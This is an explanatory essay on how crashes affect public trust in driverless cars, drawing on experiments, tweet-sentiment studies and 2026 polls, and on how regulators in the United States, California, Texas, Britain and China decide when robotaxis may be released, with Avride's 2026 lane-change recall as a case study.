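So we cannot use the answers to predict the crash rate at which people will start using driverless cars. Respondents were also judging numbers as small as one in ten million, which few people can picture. The comparison between machines and human drivers is more trustworthy, because researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other and both groups struggled with the same tiny numbers.

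The surveys about riding also leave out most of what matters to a passenger, such as the fare and the wait. A person who sets the slider at 90 per cent may still take a robotaxi at two in the morning when nothing else is available, and few passengers will look up its crash rate first. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of people who get in nervously, soon feel comfortable and may then trust the car too much.

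The safety people say they demand may be a better guide to politics than to whether they will ride. Someone who refuses a ride has to find another way home, but telling a pollster or a city council that the cars are too dangerous takes almost no effort. However, the American surveys asked whether people would ride in a self-driving car, not whether the government should let other people ride in one. A respondent who would never get into a robotaxi might still be happy for a drunk neighbour to take one instead of driving.

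## What one crash does to trust: experiments, polls and ridership

The people in those surveys judged driverless cars by their crash rates. Outside a survey, many people hear about the cars mainly when one crashes. They may lose trust in that company's cars, other companies' cars, or both, and the loss may fade within days or last for years. Researchers have good evidence that a failure lowers trust in the system that failed, and fair evidence that it lowers trust in other systems. They know much less about how long either loss lasts.

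### Why one death can matter more than thousands

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people judge risk, argued in the 1980s that how strongly a society reacts to an accident depends on what people think it means for the future, as well as on the number of deaths. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm, because people feel they understand trains. But a much smaller accident at a nuclear reactor can change a whole industry, because people take it as a warning that nobody fully controls an unfamiliar technology. Risk researchers call the second kind a signal accident.

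Part of this reaction is statistically sound. Tens of thousands of Americans die in road crashes every year, so one more death adds almost no information about how dangerous human driving is. Suppose a new robotaxi fleet causes its first death after 5 million miles. That is 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate. With only one death, the true rate could plausibly be anything from less than half the human rate to more than 90 times it. People still know very little about how dangerous the fleet is, but they have good reason to worry more than before.

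The kind of mistake also affects trust. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a paper whose experiments found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks as humans, and so read too much into its failures at tasks humans find easy. Stopping for a school bus is one such task. A person who drove around the bus would probably be reckless elsewhere too, but a Waymo that did so could still be unusually safe in ordinary traffic, as Waymo's injury record suggests. People who conclude that the car drives badly in general are probably wrong, though they are right to worry about it near school buses.

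People can also judge a company by how it responds to an accident. Cruise's silence about the dragging gave the public a reason to doubt anything else it said about safety, including its statistics.

### Trust after a failure on screen

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) tested how quickly trust falls and returns. In the study, 42 students in the United States watched simulated videos of a self-driving car, each about 26 seconds long. Half the students began each session with ten videos in which the car coped, and the other half with ten in which it failed, for example by hitting a broken-down truck in fog. Everyone then watched 20 more and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each. The car failed in one, four or six of the 20, depending on the session.

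A single failure lowered trust sharply, and the next success raised it again. A success also raised trust after two failures in a row. Three failures in a row occurred only 13 times, and the group that had begun with failures had too few cases to establish that trust rose afterwards. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a string of failures does more lasting damage than one.

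Students who had watched ten failures rated their trust between 1.6 and 1.8. After the next video, their ratings rose to between 3.3 and 3.9, and they levelled off around the fourth video. After ten successes, trust fell to its new level in about two videos. Ayoub and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier findings that trust falls steeply and recovers slowly, although the recovery here took about two minutes of video.

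The questions probably explain some of that speed. All six asked about the situation the students had just watched, such as whether the car had reacted appropriately. Someone who has just seen the car brake in time will tend to say yes, regardless of how they expect it to behave next time.

The students' decisions recovered less than their trust ratings. Halfway through each video, before they saw the outcome, they said whether they would take over. Those who had begun with failures made the right choice less often, either taking over when the car would have coped or leaving it in control when it was about to fail. They also changed their minds more often. This was true however reliable the car was in the later videos, so the first ten videos seem to have influenced the students' decisions even after their stated trust had returned.

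Preparing drivers can reduce the trust they lose after a failure. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020), drivers who had practised in virtual reality reported more trust after the first failure than those who had only watched a video or were in the control group. Their trust stayed about the same until the last failure. This fits Slovic's idea, because a failure that a driver has been told to expect is less of a warning. A company that is frank about its system's limits may therefore lose less trust when the system reaches them, though bystanders who see a crash on the news have not had this preparation.

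### Blaming one system for another's mistake

The video study concerned a single car, whereas *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examined spillover from failures in government offices, in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, participants read about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose weekly hours of home care had fallen from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. Three other studies used the same method, and in the last, all participants also learned the usual error rate for such calculations.

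| Failure described | Participants | Expected failure of another algorithm, from 1 to 7 | Expected failure of another person, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 recruited online | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300, nationally representative | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Checks for benefit fraud | 202 with technical training or jobs | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 recruited online | 5.44 | 4.77 |

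Participants expected the second algorithm to fail more than the second person, by about half to two-thirds of a point, seemingly because they thought algorithms resembled one another more than people do. In the fourth study, this belief statistically accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap. Knowing more about AI did not reduce the effect, but it disappeared in a further study when participants learned that the algorithms had little in common.

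None of the four studies in the table had a comparison group that read about no failure, so some of the gap could come from a lower opinion of algorithms that participants already held. Giving everyone the same error rate reduces this problem. The further study makes this explanation even less likely, because a general dislike of algorithms should not disappear when people hear that algorithms differ. It is unknown whether the effect is as large for cars or lasts beyond the survey.

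Judging one machine by another is often sensible. Two Waymos running the same software will probably make the same mistake near a school bus, whereas one human driver's carelessness is weak evidence about other drivers. Cars from different companies have less in common, but they may all lack training data on the same rare situations, and their makers face similar pressure to launch.

Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the whole industry is careless. Each company's chance of a serious crash in any year is 50 per cent if the industry is careless and 10 per cent if it is careful, so she puts any one company's chance at 18 per cent. After one company has a serious crash, she should raise her estimate that the industry is careless to 56 per cent, and her estimate of a rival's chance of a crash to 32 per cent.

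If the rival has gone three years without a serious crash, she should raise her estimate of its chance only from 12 to 17 per cent. So a company can protect itself from its competitors' failures by building a long safety record that outsiders can check. It can't do this if it keeps its crash descriptions secret, as Tesla does.

People may also lump together systems that work differently. Uber's crash in Tempe and a fatal crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot both happened in March 2018. Amitai Bin-Nun, who worked for a group that supports self-driving cars, warned in Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* that linking the two could cause unnecessary concern about autonomous vehicles. He had a point, since Uber was testing a car with a safety driver while Tesla was selling driver assistance to the public. But in both crashes, a human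 was supposed to be supervising the software, so people who worried about that arrangement had reason to connect them.

Officials can penalize the whole industry for one company's failure, even if passengers don't. China reportedly froze new permits for every robotaxi company after Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan. But California suspended only Cruise after the Cruise crash, and Waymo kept its permits.

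### Twitter after the 2018 deaths

*Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and the 15 days after the two crashes. Software classified each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The share of negative tweets rose from 14 to 46 per cent among those about self-driving technology, but only from 19 to 30 per cent among those about Uber.

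Negative tweets rose less for Uber than for self-driving cars, but this doesn't show that people forgave the company whose car had killed someone. Most tweets about Uber are probably about ordinary taxi rides. If about 40 per cent of the later Uber tweets concerned the crash and were as negative as those about self-driving cars, while the rest were as negative as before, 30 per cent of all the later Uber tweets would be negative.

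A negative tweet doesn't necessarily express distrust. The sentence "a self-driving car has killed a woman" mentions a death, so software may score it as negative even if the writer would happily ride in one. The people tweeting also differ from week to week, and many join in only because of the news. The study is good evidence that the crashes changed the conversation, but weaker evidence that they changed many people's minds. Fifteen days is also far too short to show a lasting loss of trust.

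In *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicle Accidents on Public Sentiment*, Sauvayre, Gable and colleagues (2024) analysed 507,873 tweets from 2012 to 2021. Average sentiment, scored from −1 to +1, turned negative in June 2016, after a Tesla driver died using Autopilot. It fell again after Herzberg's death and stayed negative through the end of 2021. The researchers conclude that the effect of the crashes seems persistent, but acknowledge that Wicki found the effect of accidents to be transient.

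| Event before the change | Average sentiment before | Average sentiment after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google announces plans for 200 self-driving cars, 2014 | 0.124 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| A Tesla driver dies using Autopilot, 2016 | 0.024 | −0.062 | 0.086 |
| Uber's test car kills Elaine Herzberg, 2018 | −0.062 | −0.147 | 0.085 |

Sauvayre and colleagues describe the 2016 change as the most significant, a fall of 358 per cent, but the percentage is so large mainly because the score was already close to zero. The largest absolute fall came earlier, after an announcement that involved no injuries. Sentiment was therefore declining before the first death, perhaps because early enthusiasm was wearing off, and might have kept declining without it. Tesla also replaced Google as the company people mentioned most, so some of the later negativity may be about Tesla itself.

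The same tweets provide a small test of Slovic's idea. Minor accidents, such as a Google car hitting a bus in February 2016, had no comparable effect. Apparently an accident became a signal only if someone died and the press covered it widely; the technology's unfamiliarity was not enough.

### Fear before and after a crash

Polls ask a sample of people directly, so they avoid some of the problems with tweets. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, asks drivers whether they would be too afraid to ride in a driverless vehicle. The share who said yes fell from 78 per cent in early 2017 to 63 per cent that December. By spring 2018 the trend had reversed, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018).

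AAA's figure fell 15 points in a year without a death like Herzberg's, so it can change a lot without one. Still, fear rose at the same time as tweets became more hostile, and the crashes are the most likely explanation for both.

The loss of trust may not have lasted. *These are the countries that trust self-driving cars the most* (Buchholz, 2020) reported that people in the six countries surveyed by the consultancy Deloitte on the whole trusted the safety of autonomous vehicles more by 2020 than they had three years earlier. The comparison begins before the 2018 deaths, so any trust those deaths destroyed had either returned by 2020 or been outweighed by other gains. This is hard to reconcile with the Twitter data, unless the people who post about driverless cars are unusually critical. Attitudes can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. *Sentiment Analysis of Autonomous Vehicles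 after Extreme Events Using Social Media Data* (2021) found a larger share of positive attitudes after the pandemic.

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* poll found that 42 per cent of Americans expected widespread use of self-driving cars to increase deaths and injuries, compared with 34 per cent when YouGov asked the same question in another survey. But the share who would feel safe as a passenger was nearly the same in both, at 25 and 26 per cent. Expectations about casualties can evidently shift by several points without changing how safe people would feel in the car, so a crash might affect the answers to one question without affecting the answers to the other.

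### Opinion in 2026

Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Seven per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable, and 16 per cent said somewhat comfortable. Seventy-one per cent said they would be not too or not at all comfortable, including 43 per cent who chose "not at all".

Later in 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* gives the full answers on how comfortable people would feel riding in one.

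| Country | Very or fairly comfortable | Very or fairly uncomfortable | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% | 12% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| United States | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% | 12% |
| France | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% | 7% |

YouGov found that 42 per cent of Americans would be very uncomfortable, almost exactly the share that told Pew they would be not at all comfortable. But 31 per cent told YouGov they would be very or fairly comfortable, while only 23 per cent gave Pew one of its three favourable answers. The different answer scales could explain this gap, so the two polls don't show that Americans became more comfortable during 2026.

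A country's own crashes don't explain the ranking well. The United States has had the best-known ones, yet Americans are more comfortable than Britons, who had only just begun to see robotaxis in London. More than 60 per cent of Britons in the YouGov study expected the cars to be bad for jobs. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes an analysis of 4,631 Americans' answers to a Pew survey, in which about 85 per cent expected job losses. Some of the discomfort in the polls may therefore have little to do with safety, and lower crash rates would not remove it.

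Americans may nevertheless be warming to self-driving cars, according to *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026), a 1 October report on a new poll. By then, Waymo's flooded cars and school-bus violations had been in the news for months. If the change is real, these reports didn't prevent it, though fear might have fallen faster without them.

Polls that campaign groups or companies pay for need to be read with more care. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), a campaign group, commissioned a survey of 2,023 American adults in March 2026, in which 81 per cent said they were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. But 83 per cent were concerned about sharing it with large tractor-trailers, which people have driven for generations. Most people seem to say yes when asked whether they are concerned, so the 81 per cent is weak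 evidence of concern about driverless cars in particular. A more useful result is that 61 per cent said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, although the group campaigns for federal requirements of this kind.

The Chinese carmaker XPeng claimed that only 13 per cent of Europeans would get into a self-driving car, compared with 70 per cent of people in China. Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds* also reports that 63 per cent of Spaniards and 34 per cent of Britons would travel in one. If the survey's six countries had equal samples, those two results would put the average at 16 per cent or more, so the figures probably come from different questions. The insurer Allianz, which wants prompt access to the cars' data after a crash, found that more than 70 per cent of people in Britain and mainland Europe thought the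 technology too new and untested (Business Motoring's *UK is most concerned in Europe about self-driving cars*).

### Who rides anyway

Five per cent of the adults in Pew's survey had ridden in a driverless car. Of these, 40 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not. The 40 per cent figure comes from only about 250 people, so it could easily be off by six points or more, but the gap is too wide to be the result of sampling error.

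Riding in a driverless taxi may make people more comfortable with the cars, or people may ride because they are already comfortable. Pew's figures imply that about 30 per cent of very comfortable adults in the country had already ridden, compared with 3 per cent of everyone else. If riding had no effect on comfort, nearly a third of the very comfortable adults would have found a driverless taxi at a time when Waymo served only ten American cities. That is possible if they cluster in those cities, but it seems more likely that the rides reassured some people. A company or university could test this by giving free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and later asking both halves how comfortable they feel.

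More surprisingly, the other 60 per cent of riders had ridden without being very comfortable with the idea, although the ride may have made some of them less comfortable. At the injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, a three-mile trip carries about a two-in-a-million chance of a reported injury. For a passenger who thought a robotaxi was twice as dangerous, the extra risk would be only another two in a million, which a shorter wait or a lower fare could easily outweigh. People also see benefits in having no driver. In the Allianz survey, 54 per cent of Britons said a self-driving car would let them do other things during the journey, and 62 per cent thought it could improve transport for disabled people.

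Waymo's growth suggests that plenty of people make this choice. The industry-wide halt that Kalra feared did not happen, and Waymo's fleet drove nearly all of its 271 million driverless miles after the Cruise crash. Waymo would have had little reason to keep adding cars and cities if that crash had permanently turned most of the public away from all robotaxis.

That total could still hide a smaller loss of trust. Some of the miles are driven without passengers, and growth depends on how many cars and permits the company has as well as on demand. Suppose a city's residents want 300,000 rides a week and the fleet can provide 100,000. If a crash halved demand, the remaining 150,000 requests would still fill every car. Passengers would wait less, and the company might have to lower its fares, but the number of rides would not change.

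One company's ridership can even rise while trust in robotaxis falls. Suppose Cruise carried 40 of every 100 robotaxi passengers and Waymo carried the other 60, and a crash then took Cruise off the streets and made 20 of the 100 give up robotaxis. If the remaining 80 all used Waymo, its ridership would grow by a third.

Researchers could estimate what would have happened without a crash by tracking weekly ride requests, including those the company couldn't meet, in a similar city. If requests fell by 12 per cent in San Francisco after a crash there and by 4 per cent in Phoenix, the difference of 8 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the local effect. It would probably understate the total effect, because people in Phoenix would have seen the news too. The companies hold these records and could also check whether passengers who stopped riding came back.

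## The rules that decide when a system may be released

In the United States, no federal official has to approve a car's driving software before it goes on the road. The federal government sets standards for vehicles and corrects defects after release, while the states decide who may drive. When software does the driving, a state can require a permit or let the company decide when the system is ready.

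### Self-certification, crash reports and recalls

Under a system called self-certification, which dates from 1966, NHTSA writes safety standards and each manufacturer declares that its own vehicles meet them. NHTSA can later buy a car and test it, or demand the evidence behind the declaration, as it has with Tesla's Cybercab. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of them specifies how well software must drive, so a company can add a learned decision system to an ordinary certified car without passing a federal driving test.

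NHTSA therefore learns about bad driving mainly from crashes. Its Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes that happen while driver assistance or an automated driving system is in use, or shortly after. Companies must report serious crashes within days, and robotaxi companies also report minor ones every month.

If the reports suggest a pattern, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the company for records. It may then move on to an engineering analysis, the stage its inquiry into Tesla's cameras has reached. The case can end without a recall, as the inquiry into Tesla's remote parking feature did, or with one, which companies usually start themselves because NHTSA can order it. If a recall seems not to have worked, NHTSA can open a recall query, as it did over Waymo's driving around school buses.

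The order does not make companies report how far their cars drove, which is a serious omission. The Dallas Observer reported that crashes involving automated driving systems fell from 118 in January 2026 to 88 in February and 31 in March. The cars may have improved or driven less, or companies may have reported some crashes late, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

### Avride's first nine months in Dallas

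Avride, the Uber partner whose safety drivers rarely intervened before its crashes, went through most of this process in 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Avride starts carrying the public in Dallas, with an operator in the driver's seat |
| 5 January to 26 March 2026 | Avride releases three updates that restrict lane changes |
| 27 April | The last of the three reaches every car |
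| 6 May | NHTSA opens an investigation into 16 crashes |
| 26 June | NHTSA asks Avride for detailed records |
| 7 August | Avride replies |
| 13 August | Avride's safety board decides that the old software warrants a recall report |
| 19 August | Avride files a recall of 223 vehicles |

NHTSA's investigators had watched video of every crash. Their *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the case, describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit stationary objects. The investigators saw signs of "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride answered that most of its cars had been moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the events, according to *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*. Both accounts can be true, since a car can respond badly to another road user's mistake.

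The harm was small, and the only injury in the count came from a crash in which an Avride car hit the open door of a parked pickup truck. According to a copy of Avride's report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, nobody reported an injury at the scene, but the other side's insurer notified Avride of one in January. Avride then raised the severity in its report. It says the insurer supplied no documents to support the claim after that notice.

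The crashes were frequent, though. Avride's cars had driven a little over two million autonomous miles by November, according to *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you've never heard of* (Koetsier, 2026). Even if they had driven all of those miles by the end of April, 16 crashes would mean one every 125,000 miles or so, and the true rate must have been higher. That is at least four times the human rate of reported crashes. People don't report small scrapes, but they also don't have a second driver watching. The Machine Record notes Avride's claim that its incidents per mile have steadily declined, but nobody can check this unless the company publishes its monthly mileage.

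NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) includes Avride's explanation of the fault. The software could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", with so little warning that the operator might not have time to prevent a collision. Carrying passengers in an unproven car had seemed acceptable because a human operator was in the seat, but the operator could not reliably catch this kind of fault.

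Avride finished installing its repair for the lane-change fault nine days before NHTSA opened the case and 114 days before the recall, so the process did not find the fault in time to matter. Avride must have noticed something by early January, when it released the first of the three updates. The investigation did make Avride review all the incidents together, along with its records of near misses. In July, Avride also began installing a collision warning for its operators. The recall put the fault on the public record and committed Avride to almost five years of progress reports.

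Under this process, NHTSA opened its case only after the crashes, when Avride had been carrying passengers for 22 weeks. Uber told customers when a robotaxi had accepted their trip and let them switch to a human driver, but other drivers could not choose whether to share the road with one.

The recall also leaves out some of NHTSA's original concerns, since it covers sideways movements but not failures to slow for stopped vehicles or avoid stationary objects. In June, Avride reported another crash in Dallas, in which its car was changing lanes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists the car's software as RC-03-27, apparently one version newer than the final repair. That report does not establish who was at fault, and a single crash is weak evidence that the repair failed. NHTSA's investigation appears to still be open.

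### California's staged permits

California requires a company to get separate permits from the state's DMV for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, in that order. Robotaxi services must also meet the Public Utilities Commission's own requirements. In April 2026 the DMV adopted stricter rules, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

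A company with ordinary-sized vehicles must now drive 50,000 miles at each of the two testing stages. Human drivers have about one reported crash every 500,000 miles. A fleet that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39 per cent chance of completing a stage without a reported crash. The minimum mileage can expose a car that makes a dangerous mistake every few thousand miles, but it provides almost no evidence about how often a car would injure people.

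Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, an applicant for a driverless deployment permit must submit its crash reports, hard braking events and vehicle immobilisations from the previous year, along with its mileage. If Avride had applied in California, officials would have seen its 16 crashes before deciding whether to let it remove the safety driver. The crashes might still have happened, because California also lets companies test on public roads with a safety driver.

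Nuro began supervised tests of its robotaxi in the Bay Area in December 2025, got its driverless testing permit in May 2026 and announced in November that it had started driving there with nobody at the wheel, according to Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*. Paying passengers are due in early 2027. Permits explain only part of this timeline, because Nuro announced the driverless tests about six months after it got the permit for them.

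A company that wants to change how or where its cars operate, for example by adding days of the week, must apply again with another 25,000 miles of testing. This rule seems to cover changes to operating limits and the level of automation, so it probably doesn't apply to routine software updates. Companies can therefore make repairs quickly, but an update like the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses could probably still reach the whole fleet without DMV review.

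### Tickets without fines, and the two-minute rule

Before 1 July 2026, a California police officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had no driver to cite. Since then, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company has 72 hours to respond, or 24 in more serious cases, according to SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026).

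The notice carries no ordinary fine, but it may still be effective. Even a $500 fine would matter little to a company with thousands of cars. A pattern of notices can lead the DMV to restrict or suspend a permit, and Cruise's suspension cost it far more than all its fines did. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San Jose State University, told CBS News in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that this was the only way to force companies to do better. But the notices will work only if the DMV acts on them.

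Two other rules are a response to driverless cars blocking fire engines in San Francisco. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, which Waymo's hotline failed to do in the power cut. Local emergency officials can also declare an area closed to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. This should help at an ordinary fire, but in a blackout, a car already stuck at a junction waiting for remote staff can't leave, so the number of staff still matters. State senator Dave Cortese, who calls the cars "unfinished technology", has introduced a bill that would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor.

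When Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled its software because smoke could confuse its robotaxis, the federal regulator, NHTSA, had only called on companies to improve their behaviour in emergencies (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

The DMV can now also restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or weather conditions without suspending the permit. On 17 November 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Elliot Slade, a passenger in a car that drove into a construction zone in May, told CBS News that it sped up among the roadworks while police pursued it, and that he thought he and his fiancée would die. Waymo had already addressed this fault in June through a federal recall.

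The recall relied on Waymo's judgement that its new software was good enough for freeways. The ban removed that decision from Waymo but let its city service continue, a more targeted response than Cruise got in 2023. But California's permit system had allowed the cars onto the freeways.

### What a safety case is

Because testing miles prove so little, California's new rules depend heavily on the safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test.

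A company might claim that its robotaxi illegally passes no more than one stopped school bus in 10,000. For this to be true, the car has to recognise the bus, its planner has to keep it waiting, and remote staff must not wrongly tell it to go. The company might have simulations showing that each of these safeguards fails once in 1,000 encounters. But any one failure can send the car past the bus, so together they allow about three illegal passes in 1,000, thirty times the claimed limit. A reader of the company's argument can find that mistake before the car encounters a school bus, and can also ask which parts of the evidence a software update has made out of date.

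California requires the safety case to cover five kinds of safety, including cybersecurity and the safety of the AI itself. The company submits a "comprehensive description" of the case and its evidence, which may leave out some of the underlying material, though the DMV can ask for more and consult outside experts. Before it grants a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). This gives officials a lot of discretion. A numerical limit would be easier to enforce, but no new company could prove that it met one for deaths.

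Federal regulators do not require a safety case. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has invited companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them. Covington notes that companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could easily make the same mistake. The reviewer therefore needs enough expertise and time to try to prove the company wrong.

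### Texas accepts the company's word

Texas long required no permit, and a 2017 law stopped its cities from making their own rules. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorisation before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Enforcement began in late May 2026.

To get authorization in Texas, a company states that it has insurance and that its vehicles can obey traffic law, reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, record data and meet federal standards. It also gives the state a plan for how emergency services should deal with the cars. California officials are supposed to test such statements against evidence, but Texas officials do not. A company that wrongly believes its software is ready will therefore make the same statement as one whose software is ready.

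The authorisation lets Texas suspend or restrict a company whose cars endanger the public, which the state could not easily do before. The law would not have screened Avride's launch in Dallas even if it had been in force, because Avride kept a human in the driver's seat.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself only after the national government has authorised it. The safety principles used in that decision must aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. But nobody knows how often careful and competent drivers crash, so officials will have to define the standard in measurable terms.

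Each authorised car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is in control, but can be prosecuted for ignoring a proper request to take over. After a crash, the victim claims from the car's insurer, which can then claim from the manufacturer. In Tempe, the only person charged was the one in the driver's seat. These rules avoid that result for authorised cars, but they would not have covered Uber's car, which was a prototype on test.

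The Act also creates a duty of candour. A company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information it should have given them, and the offence is more serious if somebody then dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can be personally liable. At Cruise, the company paid the fine for a false crash report, rather than the people who approved it. Managers who risk prison have a much stronger reason to report problems to the authorities.

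Most of this is not yet in operation. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, after it has settled the safety principles. In 2025 it decided to allow pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. Robotaxis are now appearing in London before the main law has taken full effect.

### China's pilots and its limits on advertising

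China also requires approval before release, through pilot permits that specify the company, model and roads. Cities issue robotaxi permits in stages, and national ministries select carmakers for trials of more automated private cars. In December 2025 the ministries cleared the first two Level 3 models, each on specified roads and at limited speeds. The government also restricts how carmakers advertise and test driver assistance. After a Xiaomi car crashed in March 2025 and killed three people shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving and to stop trying out unfinished software on customers. Tesla's sales of test versions of FSD to American owners would be hard to reconcile with those instructions. The weakness of the Chinese system is that officials can halt permits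 for a whole industry, as they reportedly did after the Wuhan stoppage, without telling the public what went wrong.

### What Congress is considering

Congress has tried since 2017 to pass a law on self-driving cars. The leading proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which a House subcommittee approved in February. It would require a safety case from companies nationwide. It would also raise the number of vehicles NHTSA can exempt from standards written for human drivers from 2,500 to 90,000 a year per manufacturer. States would have less power to set their own performance rules.

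Whether this would make the public safer depends on who reads the safety cases. If companies only had to write them and keep them ready, the law could replace California's review with something closer to Texas's declaration. Lawyers saw "legislative momentum" in mid-2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *Product Safety, Investigations, and Recalls*, but no such bill appears to have become law.

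Covington warns that federal law may override the design requirements in California's rules, such as a light showing that the system is driving. The Teamsters union is suing over the part of the rules that allows driverless lorries (CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*).

### Approve first or correct later

Prior approval can slow down improvements. If an official had to clear every update and took 60 days over each, a fault that injured one person a month would injure two more people while its repair waited for approval. The RAND argument about waiting also applies to officials, who have a reason to be too slow. People will blame them for a death caused by a car they approved, but nobody can name the person who died because they delayed a safer one.

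Approval also favours companies that are already large. A safety case costs about as much to write for 50 cars as for 5,000. Waymo's fleet covers 25,000 miles in roughly an hour, while a new company with 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, needs almost two weeks. This may help explain why the industry association that represents Waymo's interests praised California's new rules as a "clear, workable path".

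Correcting faults after release avoids these drawbacks and reveals problems that nobody would have thought to test for. Avride repaired its lane-change fault within five months of launch, without waiting for permission. But it learned how its cars behaved partly from their collisions with other people's cars.

The timing also changes who loses from delay. A company that needs a permit has good reason to answer questions quickly. Once its cars are on the road, it can keep earning money while investigators wait, and Tesla has repeatedly obtained extra time to answer NHTSA. I think this is the best reason to require approval at some point, even if the reviewing official is no better at predicting crashes than the company.

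A regulator could let a company start on modest evidence and require a convincing safety case before its fleet grows. Fixing faults after release is much easier to defend while a fleet is small. Avride had about 200 cars, and its mistakes caused 16 crashes in five months. With the same fault, a fleet the size of Waymo's, some 3,800 cars, would have had around 300.
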